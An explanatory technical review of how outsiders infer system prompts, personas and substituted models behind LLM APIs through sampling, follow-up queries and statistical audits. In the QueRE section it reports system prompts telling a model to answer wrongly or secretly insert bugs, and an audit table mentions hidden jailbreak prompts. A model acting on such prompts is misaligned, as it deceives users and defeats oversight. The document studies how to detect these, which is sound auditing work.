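In the procedure that Karvonen and colleagues describe, top-k and top-p truncation set the logits of unlikely tokens to minus infinity, so no amount of noise can select them. Truncation doesn't change the ratios between the remaining tokens' probabilities, so a user can still work those out, but can't recover anything about the removed tokens.

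Truncation can hide the difference between two states or make it obvious. With a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.6, only token 1 survives in either A or B, so sampling can't separate them. With a top-p of 0.9, tokens 1 and 2 survive in A, while tokens 1 and 3 survive in B. A single appearance of token 2 then rules out B, and if the state is A, token 2 appears within fewer than four samples on average. This depends on knowing the threshold exactly, because tokens 1 and 2 have a combined probability of 0.910 in A, just above the cutoff.

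Raising the temperature can bring back tokens that the top-p filter would otherwise remove, but only if the serving software applies the temperature before the filter, as some does. In state A, for example, the probabilities of tokens 1 and 2 add up to only 0.814 at a temperature of 2, so a top-p of 0.9 keeps token 3 as well.

#### Answers of several tokens

The rule for one token doesn't extend to whole answers. Suppose a customer asks for a refund, and the first token of the assistant's reply is "No" with probability 0.4 or "Yes" with probability 0.6. "No" is a complete answer. "Yes" continues in one of three equally likely ways, such as "Yes, within 30 days", so each of those complete answers has probability 0.2.

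"No" is the most likely complete answer, with a probability of 0.40, but "Yes" is the most likely first token. The software applies the temperature to each token in turn, so lowering it to 0.5 reduces the probability of "No" to 0.31. If the temperature applied to whole answers, the same change would raise that probability to 0.57. Greedy decoding never produces "No".

This happens because the sum in the denominator of the formula depends on the preceding tokens. Reversing the calculation for a whole answer would require the full distribution at every step. A user can avoid this by asking for a one-token answer or by counting only the first token.

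Each sampled token joins the context, so a reply that begins with an unlikely token continues from hidden states that the model seldom reaches. If each token had a 1 percent chance of derailing the reply, 87 percent of 200-token replies would derail. High temperatures therefore suit short answers much better than long ones. Each token in a 200-token reply also comes from a different context, so these tokens are not equivalent to the first tokens of 200 replies to the same prompt.

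#### Unseen reasoning

When a model reasons before it answers, each request can generate different reasoning. If r is a reasoning text, the probability of an answer is

P(answer) = Σᵣ P(r) P(answer | r)

The user's samples therefore come from a mixture of hidden states. Suppose half of the reasoning texts lead to "Yes" with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3. The user will count about 60 percent "Yes", as if a single hidden state had given "Yes" a probability of 0.6.

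The temperature rule also fails for mixtures. For a single state, lowering the temperature to 0.5 would raise a probability of 0.6 to 0.69. In the mixture, the two probabilities would become 0.988 and 0.155, which average 0.57. Actually changing the temperature would also alter which reasoning texts the model generates.

This problem now affects some models at every setting. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, users can't turn that model's reasoning off, and the API leaves the reasoning text empty by default. Asking the model to repeat its internal reasoning in the reply may trigger a refusal. An effort setting controls how much the model reasons, and it defaults to medium, whereas the previous model defaulted to high. Changing the effort changes the mixture, so all samples for one estimate should use the same setting.

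### Variation at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but replies can still vary. Anthropic told developers who had relied on temperature zero in its earlier models that the setting had never guaranteed identical outputs. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which the company Thinking Machines Lab ran the same input 1,000 times through Qwen3 235B with greedy decoding and got 80 different outputs.

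The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. On a machine that keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. A different order of addition can likewise shift a model's logits slightly. If two tokens are almost tied, the shift may change which one ranks first, and the rest of the reply then diverges.

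*The Token Not Taken* (2026) argues that rounding is only part of the explanation, because identical batches can give identical results. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions, so one user's result can depend on how many other people are using the service. Karvonen and colleagues add that some models route each token to one of several subnetworks, and the choice can depend on the other requests in the batch.

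Hardware also affects how much token probabilities vary. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of two graphics processor models, two processor counts and three batch sizes. The probability of the top token varied slightly more on Nvidia's A100 than on its L40S, and larger batches consistently reduced the variation. Using four processors instead of two appeared to increase the variation on the L40S, but not reliably on the A100.

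Comparing greedy replies is a crude way to detect such variation, because the text changes only when the top token does. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) proposes measuring the standard deviation and range of each token's probability over repeated runs at a temperature of 1. An outsider needs logprobs to do this, but the method detects small changes that don't alter the greedy reply.

For most inferences about persona, the numerical variation is small compared with the randomness of sampling. When Karvonen and colleagues had a second party recompute each token of a provider's reply from the same preceding text and random seed, more than 98 percent of the tokens matched. This is compatible with the 80 different outputs, because one changed token early in a long reply can change everything after it.

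To test whether a system prompt has changed, a user should compare two sets of repeated replies and check whether the replies differ more between the sets than within each set.

### Experiments on personas and opinions

Researchers who use language models to simulate survey respondents have often tested the effect of temperature, because simulated answers tend to be more uniform than real ones. Williams and colleagues repeated their survey at temperatures from 0.6 to 1.0 and measured the variance of the answers to each question. On their scale, a variance of 0 means all the answers are identical, and 0.25 means they are split evenly between the two extremes.

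Raising the temperature to 1.0 increased the persona-prompted Phi-3's average variance only from 0.068 to 0.078, which was still below the variance of the human answers. OpinionGPT, a version of the same model fine-tuned on posts from online communities for each group, had a variance of 0.104 at a temperature of 0.6. Fine-tuning therefore increased the variance by 0.036, more than three times as much as raising the temperature did.

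The counts help explain why the temperature had so little effect. When Phi-3 answered as a liberal at a temperature of 0.9, it gave the same answer in every sample for 17 of the 193 questions. Since there were about 500 samples per question, the other answers to each of these questions probably had a combined probability below 0.6 percent. If a single alternative had a probability of 0.6 percent, its logit would be 4.6 below the top one, and raising its probability to 10 percent would require a temperature of about 2.1.

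Such temperatures are rarely usable. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) tested models on cultural norms for expressing emotion and found that most gave incoherent responses at a temperature of 2. Williams and colleagues found that invalid answers rose markedly even between 0.6 and 1.0, although the higher settings reduced the number of questions that received only one distinct answer.

Within the usable range, most other studies also find that temperature has small effects. In *Expressing Social Emotions*, some differences between temperatures were statistically significant, but nearly all were too small to matter in practice. In *Llms, Virtual Users, and Bias* (2025), Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, predicted survey answers. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 51.1 percent at a temperature of 0.1 and 49.5 percent at 1.

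*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found more consistently that lowering the temperature made the simulated answers less accurate, with the same result under every prompting method tested, including persona prompts. One would expect this if a low temperature hides minority answers that the model represents.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) was designed to test five models at six temperatures, but Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 stayed at their default settings throughout. Their six sets of answers were therefore repeats of the same experiment and serve as an accidental control. Their summary scores still varied, with ranges of 0.12 and 0.08. Two of the three models whose temperature did change, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, had ranges of 0.03 and 0.10. Sampling error alone could therefore explain the apparent effect of temperature in these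 two models, although a small real effect could have gone undetected.

### Sampling variation and variation in the hidden state

Changing the context can spread out a model's answers more than raising the temperature does. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) tested three open-weight models on six questions with five possible answers each. Entropy, which measures how evenly the answers are spread, is at most 2.32 bits for five answers. Human answers averaged 2.20 bits, but a persona with no background information averaged 1.24 and put 60 percent of its answers on the midpoint. Conditioning the personas on one other questionnaire raised the entropy to 2.01 bits at the same temperature, far more than any increase in temperature did.

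The likely explanation is that different background information puts the model into different hidden states, and these prefer different answers. Statisticians separate the two sources of spread with the law of total variance:

total variance = average variance within a context + variance of the averages between contexts

Suppose half of the simulated respondents answer "Yes" with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3. If "Yes" counts as 1 and "No" as 0, the total variance is 0.24. Sampling contributes 0.15 of this, and the difference between the two groups contributes 0.09. Near a temperature of zero, the first group always answers "Yes" and the second always "No". The total variance is then 0.25, all from the difference between the groups.

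The overall spread has hardly changed, even though the sampling variation has disappeared. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) found very similar averages and spreads at three temperatures. Those results alone would be weak evidence about individual respondents, but the study also matched each respondent's answers across temperatures and found strong correlations, which suggests that most of the differences between its simulated respondents came from their contexts rather than the random draw.

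A user can separate sampling variation from differences in hidden state by sampling each known context several times. Variation within a context comes from sampling, apart from small numerical effects, and any further variation between contexts points to different hidden states. A single answer from each context isn't enough to distinguish the two. With a fixed budget, taking more samples per prompt means testing fewer prompts.

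The serving software can also change a model's outputs. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in Anthropic's serving software that for weeks kept it from selecting the most likely tokens. Users who wrote in English sometimes got Thai or Chinese characters in response. An outsider might have wrongly blamed the model or a new system prompt.

When the reasoning is hidden, the user doesn't know which replies came from which context. Anthropic's API partly solves this by letting the user send back a block of reasoning unread, which the model keeps in the conversation. The user could collect several first replies with identical visible text, send each one back with its reasoning, and ask the same follow-up question many times. If the answers differ more between first replies than between repeats after the same reply, the hidden reasoning has probably put the model into different states. But Claude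 Opus 5.5 may also reason afresh before each follow-up answer, so even the repeats would come from a mixture of contexts.

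## Varying the prompt

After a customer has asked the shop's assistant the same question 200 times, asking it again adds very little information. Changing the prompt can add much more. A new question can distinguish hidden states that produce the same answer to the old one. For example, two assistants may both give their name as Ada but answer differently about refunds. Rewording the same question can also change the answer when the trait of interest has not changed, and the two effects are easy to confuse.

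Rewording has this effect because it changes the final hidden state h. If h shifts by Δh, the gap between the logits for "Yes" and "No" changes by (w_yes − w_no) · Δh, where w_yes and w_no are the two tokens' rows of the output matrix W. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) treats the whole model as a function and explains its sensitivity with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its slope there. Suppose a rewording lowers the gap by 0.6. If the gap was 0.2, the probability of "Yes" falls from 0.55 to 0.40, but if it was 4, the probability only falls from 0.98 to 0.97. Questions with nearly tied answers are therefore the most sensitive to wording and to small differences in persona.

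Each prompt produces different activations, so an outsider who combines answers to many prompts can infer only what stays the same across the prompts, such as a system prompt or a persona.

### Choosing and writing the questions

The best questions are those the model would answer differently depending on which candidate state it is in. If a customer suspects that the shop has told Ada never to offer refunds, and can rent the same model, they can run it with and without that instruction and record how often the model answers "Yes" to various questions. The rates in the table are invented. The last column shows the average number of samples needed for evidence of 20 to 1 when the assistant doesn't have the instruction.

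| Question | "Yes" without the instruction | "Yes" with it | Samples for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is your name Ada? | 0.95 | 0.95 | No number is enough |
| Can I get a refund on a broken kettle? | 0.70 | 0.15 | 4 |
| Can I return a kettle after three years? | 0.05 | 0.02 | 184 |

Liu and colleagues used a model's weights to optimise such a question, but a customer has to find good ones by trial.

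The customer should then write several paraphrases of each question and vary the order and labels of any answer options. Suppose the model's real preference for "Yes" is a logit gap of t, and the first option gets a bonus of b. The gap is t + b when "Yes" comes first and t − b when it comes second, so averaging the two gives t. With t = 0.5 and b = 1.2, the probability of "Yes" is 0.85 when it comes first and 0.33 when it comes second, compared with 0.62 without the order effect.

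Changing the order of the answer options can have a large effect on a model's answers. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) tested a model on 32 yes/no cases, with "Yes" as option A and then as option B. The model's answer changed with the order in 18 to 28 of the cases, depending on how the prompt presented them. Answers chosen at random would have changed in only about 16. The test was small and used synthetic cases.

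*R.U.Psycho?* (2025) varied order and labels together by reversing the answer options of a depression questionnaire and relabelling them so that higher numbers meant lower risk. It then converted the scores back to a common scale. *Style over Story* (2025) studied models' preferences among 200 narrative options, shuffling the options on every run and using five framings of the task.

Each question should go into a fresh conversation, or into its own copy of an existing conversation if it is a follow-up.

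The customer should set some prompts aside for checking. Suppose 100 candidate questions each have a "Yes" rate of 0.5 in both states. With 20 samples per state, the largest difference among them would be about 0.4 by chance. A real difference should appear again in new samples and in paraphrases that weren't used to choose the question.

### Dividing a fixed number of calls

Suppose a question has a "Yes" rate that averages 0.5 over all reasonable wordings, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between wordings, and the customer can afford 200 calls. The variance between wordings is 0.2² = 0.04. For a wording with a "Yes" rate of p, the variance of a single reply is p(1 − p), which averages

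E[p] − E[p²] = 0.5 − (0.5² + 0.2²) = 0.21

With m wordings and n samples of each, the standard error of the overall "Yes" rate is therefore

SE = √(0.04 / m + 0.21 / (mn))

| Wordings (m) | Samples of each (n) | Variance from wording | Variance from sampling | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.0400 | 0.00105 | 0.203 |
| 5 | 40 | 0.0080 | 0.00105 | 0.095 |
| 40 | 5 | 0.0010 | 0.00105 | 0.045 |
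| 200 | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.00105 | 0.035 |

The sampling part is the same in every plan, because each uses 200 calls. Using 40 wordings instead of five cuts the standard error by more than half. Using 200 wordings reduces it slightly further, but with only one reply to each, the customer could no longer tell how much of the variation came from the wording. A customer who used five wordings and treated all 200 replies as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.035, when the true figure is 0.095.

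The formula assumes the wordings are a random sample. If one person writes all 40 and each leans slightly towards "Yes", the average will too, no matter how many there are.

Repeating a prompt is especially wasteful when the answer hardly varies. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) gave personas a clinical questionnaire 50 times, and for 30 percent of the combinations of item and condition, every run produced the same score. Most of those calls would have been more useful for testing other wordings of the prompt.

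Using the same set of wordings to compare two states can remove much of the variance in the difference between them. Suppose the customer spends 200 calls on each of two assistants, using five wordings for each. The standard error of the difference is 0.135 if the two sets of wordings are unrelated. It falls to 0.046 if both assistants get the same five wordings and each wording shifts both by the same amount, because the wording effects then cancel. In practice they will cancel only partly, because a wording may affect one persona more than another.

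### QueRE

*Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries* (Sam, Finzi and Kolter, 2025) introduces QueRE, a method that combines many answers by turning them into a list of numbers and training a simple classifier on it. Sam and Finzi called these lists black-box representations in an earlier workshop paper, *Eliciting Black-Box Representations from LLMs through Self-Queries*.

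In the main experiments, the goal was to predict whether a model had answered a question correctly. If x is the question and a the model's greedy answer, QueRE adds a follow-up question qⱼ and records

zⱼ = P("Yes" | x, a, qⱼ)

counting only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". It does this separately for about 50 follow-up questions. Sam and colleagues wrote a few themselves, such as "Are you sure?", and had GPT-4 generate 40 more. Some of these had little to do with the answer, such as "Can you create images?" and "Do you have a personality?" They also included the model's confidence before and after answering and, on tasks with a fixed set of answers, the probability of each. They then trained a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of these numbers and converts it into a probability that the answer is correct.

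#### Comparison with activation probes

Sam and colleagues compared QueRE with a linear activation probe trained on the hidden state at the last token. They scored both by AUROC, the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, along with the score from a single follow-up question, "Do you think your answer is correct?"

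| Task | Activation probe | Single question | QueRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (facts) | 0.652 | 0.850 | 0.948 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 0.699 | 0.793 | 0.949 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 0.786 | 0.676 | 0.840 |
| HaluEval (detecting false claims) | 0.605 | 0.504 | 0.678 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.891 | 0.549 | 0.833 |
| DHate (detecting hate speech) | 0.978 | 0.661 | 0.858 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 0.593 | 0.516 | 0.533 |

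QueRE did better on four tasks and the activation probe on three. The probe was ahead on CommonsenseQA, but with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, QueRE scored higher on that task, 0.964 to 0.948. On OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, QueRE scored only 0.68 to 0.71 on the first two tasks in the table.

QueRE can beat an activation probe without contradicting the data processing inequality, because the probe reads only one vector, while QueRE runs the model about 50 more times on the same question and answer. Each run can attend to the earlier positions, so the follow-up answers can use information that the probe's vector lacks. A classifier with about 50 inputs is also less likely to overfit than one with thousands. When Sam and colleagues trained on SQuAD and tested on Natural Questions with the 70-billion-parameter model, QueRE scored 0.896 and the probe 0.490. Beating this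 kind of probe doesn't show that outputs contain more information than the full hidden state.

#### Estimating the probabilities by sampling

If an API doesn't return probabilities, a user can ask each follow-up question k times and use the share of "Yes" answers. Sam and colleagues prove that, with n training examples, the error in the classifier's weights shrinks at a rate of

1/√n + √n/k

so k has to grow faster than the square root of n. In their experiment with GPT-3.5 on HaluEval, sampling reduced the AUROC by less than 2 points (0.02). But GPT-3.5's score on that task was only 0.589 even with the reported probabilities, so there was little to lose. They also drew the samples from those probabilities instead of calling the API repeatedly. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that sampling preserves a score of 0.95.

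Sampling each of fifty questions 20 times would also take 1,000 calls for every answer the user wants to check. On SQuAD, Sam and colleagues got an AUROC of about 0.90 with five to ten questions, so a smaller set may be enough.

#### Detecting a system prompt

Sam and colleagues also used QueRE to detect system prompts that made a model misbehave. They gave GPT-4o mini three harmful system prompts, such as an instruction to answer incorrectly, and three helpful ones. QueRE distinguished the two groups with 93 percent accuracy on BoolQ. On coding tasks, it identified every case in which a system prompt instructed the model to secretly insert bugs. It could also distinguish between different models almost perfectly.

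A mild system prompt was much harder to detect. When Sam and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to be "a helpful and cautious assistant", QueRE's questions could distinguish it from the same model without a system prompt only 54 percent of the time, even though the two contexts almost certainly produced different hidden states. Sam and colleagues count this as a strength, because harmless changes won't set off a detector for harmful ones. But it is a failure for someone who wants to know whether there is a system prompt at all.

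#### What the features represent

QueRE predicts a model's behaviour but does not reconstruct its activations, because about 50 numbers could not determine a vector of 4,096 numbers. Its classifier is trained on examples with known labels, such as correct and incorrect answers, and learns which patterns of "Yes" probabilities go with each label.

The follow-up answers can be useful even if they aren't true. Sam and colleagues replaced the questions with unrelated sentences, such as one about winds whispering through an ancient forest, and the resulting probabilities still helped predict correctness, though generally less well. They describe the features as "abstract inputs" rather than explanations. A high probability of "Yes" after "Do you have a personality?" may therefore help identify a persona without being evidence that the model has a personality.

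### How much wording and format change measured traits

Psychologists test a questionnaire's parallel-forms reliability by checking whether two versions of it give the same person the same score. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of research that applies psychology to language models, argues that models often fail this test. It cites one study in which trivial changes, such as new option labels, could change a model's answers more than 70 percent of the time.

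In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) measured how varying the prompt affects models' personality scores. They gave open models two standard questionnaires in 250 question orders, asking the questions one after another in a single conversation. They set the temperature to zero, so sampling could have caused little of the variation. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, the answers to individual questions had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Paraphrasing the questions added variation in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, but had no significant effect in the 19 smaller ones.

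When Tosato and colleagues compared models with and without reasoning at a temperature of 0.6, turning on reasoning generally made the answers vary more, although many models assigned higher probabilities to the answers they gave. This is probably because each run produced different reasoning, which made a different answer highly probable. Keeping earlier questions in the conversation made small models much less consistent and large models more consistent.

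The situation a prompt describes can also change a model's measured personality. *PTCBENCH* (2026) found that personality scores hardly varied across repeated tests in a neutral context but shifted when the prompt placed the model in a particular location or event. The shifts were limited for models used on their own and largest for AutoGen, a framework for building AI agents.

Some changes of format have little effect, though. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian attitudes, reversed the order of the answer options and found that average scores moved by only about 0.03. Across models, the scores from the two orders correlated at 0.93 for multiple-choice answers and 0.73 for open ones. In the same benchmark, an authoritarian system prompt moved most models from disagreeing with authoritarian statements to agreeing. The hidden instruction thus had a much larger effect than the order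 of the options, and an outsider needs that difference to tell the two effects apart.

Results that agree across wordings may not agree across answer orders. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) measured how much OLMo-3 7B Instruct gave in to user pushback on each item. The pattern across items correlated at 0.92 between two wordings but at −0.01 between two answer orders. Part of the problem was measuring in probabilities. An item with a probability already near 1 has little room to rise, and the answer order can change which items are near 1. On a log-odds scale, which has no ceiling, the correlation between orders was at least 0.57. Comparisons across answer orders are therefore worth checking on both scales.

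Format may also affect some aspects of a measurement more than others. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), answer order and the number of scale points mainly affected where a model's answers fell on the scale. Each model's broader tendencies stayed comparatively stable.

#### Asking about a trait and observing it

Changing the kind of question can change which trait a test measures. In *ActTraitBench*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a personality questionnaire, then had them make 11 decisions that reveal the same traits in people, such as how many points to allocate. Most models reflected an assigned persona more consistently in their self-reports than in their decisions.

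Yang and colleagues measured the gap as the average squared difference between self-reported and behavioural scores. It was 0.445 for people, 0.234 for Qwen3 8B and 1.541 for the largest Qwen3 model they tested. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, had a gap of only 0.189, but both sets of its scores were close to the midpoint, so the agreement means little. Self-reports and decisions are therefore not paraphrases of each other, and averaging their scores would hide a real difference.

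### How much of the instability is measurement error

Some researchers reply that much of this instability comes from the tests. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) evaluated seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. On a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 had a standard deviation of 0.28 across templates when answers were scored by the probabilities of the answer options. When another model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. The rigid scoring had counted many correct answers as wrong. Similarly, someone who identifies a persona by searching replies for "I'm Ada" could miss "You can call me Ada".

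However, a stable average can hide changes in individual answers. When people checked a sample of the replies, they found that for 27 percent of the questions, some of the 12 templates produced a correct answer and others a wrong one. Personality questions can't be scored this way because, unlike the questions in this test, they have no right answers.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, studied a different error. They separate a model's trait θ from its response bias b, a tendency to choose one end of the scale or one labelled option whatever the question. On a scale with midpoint m, the answer to an item is

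x = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

where k is 1 for a forward item, such as "I worry about things", and −1 for a reverse item, such as "I keep my cool". If F and R are the average answers to forward and reverse items, then

θ ≈ m + (F − R) / 2

b ≈ (F + R) / 2 − m

If a model averages 4.5 on forward items and 2.5 on reverse items, on a scale from 1 to 5, its trait score is 4 and its bias is 0.5. With only forward items, the score would have been 4.5. A model that answers 4 to everything has a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1. Five of the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested gave the same answer to every item.

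Across people, the averages for forward and reverse items were strongly negatively correlated, as they should be if people differ mainly in their traits. Across models, the correlations were between 0.61 and 0.81. For a correlation of ρ, bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the variation between respondents, which is 81 to 90 percent for the models and 9 to 16 percent for people. The bias was smaller in commercial models, but leading ones such as GPT-5.4 still gave noticeably different profiles on forward and reverse items.

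Meyer and colleagues found that the direction and size of this bias were fairly stable within each model, at least on similar tests. Repeated sampling therefore wouldn't remove it, and neither would paraphrasing if all the paraphrases were worded in the same direction. A test made only of forward items can even look highly reliable, because the bias pushes every answer the same way. Reversing the answer scale for every item didn't solve the problem. Meyer and colleagues suggest that reversing it for half of the items might, but they haven't tested this.

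The 81 to 90 percent figure applies to differences between models in their default state, so it doesn't rule out detecting a persona within one model. If the shop's model has the same bias with and without the instruction to be Ada, the bias cancels when a customer compares the two. But an instruction that makes the assistant more agreeable could change the bias, and only reverse items would reveal this.

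Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, found that models also differ in ways that bias can't explain. They had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how abstract a word is, with five repeats at a temperature of 1. They split each rating into five parts:

rating = overall average + word + model + (model × word) + noise

The word term is what all the models agree on, and the model term is one model's tendency to rate everything high or low. The interaction, model × word, is how a model differs on a particular word after removing both. It accounted for 16.9 percent of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8 percent for how pleasant a word is to 34.0 percent for its association with gender. If there were no real interaction, its share would have been below 0.033 percent. A model's deviations on one scale were also easier to predict from its own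 deviations on the other scales than from other models' deviations.

The same design would work for personas, with candidate system prompts in place of models and questions in place of words. A general tendency to say "Yes" could come from the persona, the wording or the answer format, but a distinctive pattern across many questions is harder to attribute to wording or format. The customer would have to add the paraphrases as a separate factor and check that the pattern holds across them. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the patterns they found persist when the words appear in context, and whether they predict how a model behaves.

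## Testing which model is answering

An outsider can often test which model is answering by comparing its replies with those of a verified copy. If a reseller advertises Llama 3.1 8B, anyone can download the weights, run them and check whether the reseller's replies look the same. Outsiders rarely have a verified example of a persona to compare with, so researchers have tested inferences about personas less thoroughly.

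Resellers can save money by replacing the advertised model with a smaller one or with a quantised copy, which stores each weight with fewer bits.

### The null hypothesis

Let P(y | x) be the probability that a trusted reference answers prompt x with the completion y, and Q(y | x) the same probability for the API. The null hypothesis is that

P(y | x) = Q(y | x)

for every completion y and every prompt x in the test. Both sides must use the same decoding settings, since a lower temperature would make the distributions differ even if the weights were identical. The reference can be a local copy of the model. It can also be the API's own replies from last month, in which case the test checks whether the service has changed.

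A tester can't estimate all these probabilities by counting. Llama 3's vocabulary allows about 10²⁵⁵ completions of 50 tokens, so a small sample may not contain the same one twice. Each of the following tests reduces a completion to something simpler. The tests differ in power, the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is false.

### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare completions position by position. Their Hamming kernel, k, counts the positions at which two completions of the same prompt have the same token. They then estimate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between the two distributions:

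MMD = average k within the reference sample + average k within the API sample − 2 × average k between the samples

Suppose a tester asks the reference and the API the same refund question three times each. The reference answers "Yes within 30 days" twice and "Yes within 14 days" once. The API answers "Yes for 30 days" twice and "Yes for 14 days" once. If each word is a token, two replies from the same side match in 10/3 positions on average, and two replies from different sides match in 23/9. The estimate is 10/3 + 10/3 − 2 × 23/9, or about 1.56.

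To find out whether 1.56 is unusually large, the tester can run a permutation test by pooling the six replies and recalculating the MMD for every way of splitting them into two groups of three. The p-value is the share of splits that give an MMD at least as large as the real one. Of the 20 possible splits, only the real one and the same split with the groups swapped reach 1.56, so the p-value is 0.1. Three replies per side are too few to reject the null hypothesis at the usual 0.05 level, even though the API never used the reference's wording.

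Gao and colleagues measured the test's power with 25 prompts that asked the model to continue a Wikipedia passage. They compared five open models with altered copies, some quantised and others watermarked (made to produce text with a hidden statistical pattern that identifies it). With an average of 10 samples per prompt, the median power was 77.4 percent. The test was much weaker against copies that stored weights in 16 bits instead of 32. It always detected when an entirely different model was substituted, except between members of the Llama family. For example, it had 76 percent power to distinguish Llama 3 8B from Llama 3.1 8B.

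In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues ran the test on 31 commercial endpoints, each a Llama model served by a particular provider. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as faithful, and rejected an endpoint only if it differed from both. Eleven failed. Each audit cost less than $1. The results apply to the services as they were two years ago.

### The rank-based uniformity test

Asking the same question ten times could alert a dishonest provider, who might then send the tester's requests to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that sends each prompt to the API only once. It uses ordinary user questions, so its traffic should look normal.

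For each prompt, the tester also generates 100 replies with a local copy of the advertised model, then uses that copy to score all 101 replies, including the API's. At each position in a reply, the local copy ranks the vocabulary by probability, and the tester records the rank of the reply's token. The score is the average natural logarithm of these ranks. For example, a three-token reply with ranks 1, 1 and 4 scores (0 + 0 + 1.386) / 3 = 0.46.

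The next step is to find the API reply's percentile among the local replies. If 62 of the 100 local replies have lower scores and none are tied, the percentile is 0.62. When the API runs the advertised model, its reply is another draw from the same distribution, so over many prompts the percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 1. Percentiles that bunch near 1 would mean the API often returns tokens that are unlikely under the reference.

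The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far n percentiles, sorted from lowest to highest, are from an even spread:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

Four percentiles of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give 0.02, while 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61.

Zhu and colleagues simulated a provider that sends only some requests to a substitute model. The table shows the test's power averaged over every share of substituted requests from 0 to 100 percent. A test that couldn't detect anything would score about 0.05, its rate of false alarms.

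| Substitute | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Hidden jailbreak prompts | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.82 |

The jailbreak prompts were system prompts that push a model to ignore its safety training. Both tests detected them more easily than they detected any quantised copy. The rank-based test was no better than chance at detecting the 8-bit copies of Mistral and Gemma.

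The MMD test looks weaker here than in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, who found it good at detecting 8-bit copies. But each measurement of the test's power applies only to the design used, and the two designs differed. Zhu and colleagues gave the test 100 API replies of at most 30 tokens, sampled at a temperature of 0.5. Gao and colleagues used 250 replies of 50 tokens, sampled at a temperature of 1, all from the altered model.

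### DiFR

Both of these tests have to allow for the randomness of sampling. DiFR (divergence from reference), which Karvonen and colleagues published in November 2025, removes most of it by fixing the sampling seed. A tester who knows the seed can reproduce the noise gᵢ that the provider's software added to each logit, run the advertised model on the same text and work out which token should have had the largest total. If v is that token and c is the one the provider returned, the score is

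δ = (z_v + T g_v) − (z_c + T g_c)

Suppose "Ada" has a logit of 5 and "Assistant" a logit of 3, the temperature is 1, and the seed produces noise of 0.2 and 1.5. The totals are 5.2 and 4.5, so a faithful server should return "Ada". If the API returns "Assistant", δ is 0.7. A test based only on the distribution would not flag "Assistant", which appears in about 12 percent of samples. With this seed, however, returning "Assistant" would require an error of at least 0.7 in the gap between the logits, which is much more than rounding usually causes.

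One token is still not enough, because even a 4-bit model usually picks the same token as the original. Karvonen and colleagues therefore average the scores over many tokens, capping extreme values. They use AUC, the same measure as QueRE's AUROC, to measure how well these averages separate altered setups from faithful ones. For a 4-bit version of Qwen3 30B, the AUC was 0.978 with 100 tokens and 0.999 with 300. Storing only the model's attention memory at 8 bits was harder to detect, with an AUC of 0.922 at 300 tokens and 0.998 at 3,000. A temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 was harder still, with an AUC of only 0.77 at 10,000 tokens. One reason is that ordinary differences between graphics processors already noticeably affected this model's scores.

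Karvonen and colleagues argue that fixing the seed also makes cheating harder. They adjusted the temperature of a quantised model until its tokens were, on average, as probable under the reference model as the reference model's own. A detector based on that average did little better than chance, while DiFR still worked. They didn't try this attack on the MMD or rank-based tests, which use different information.

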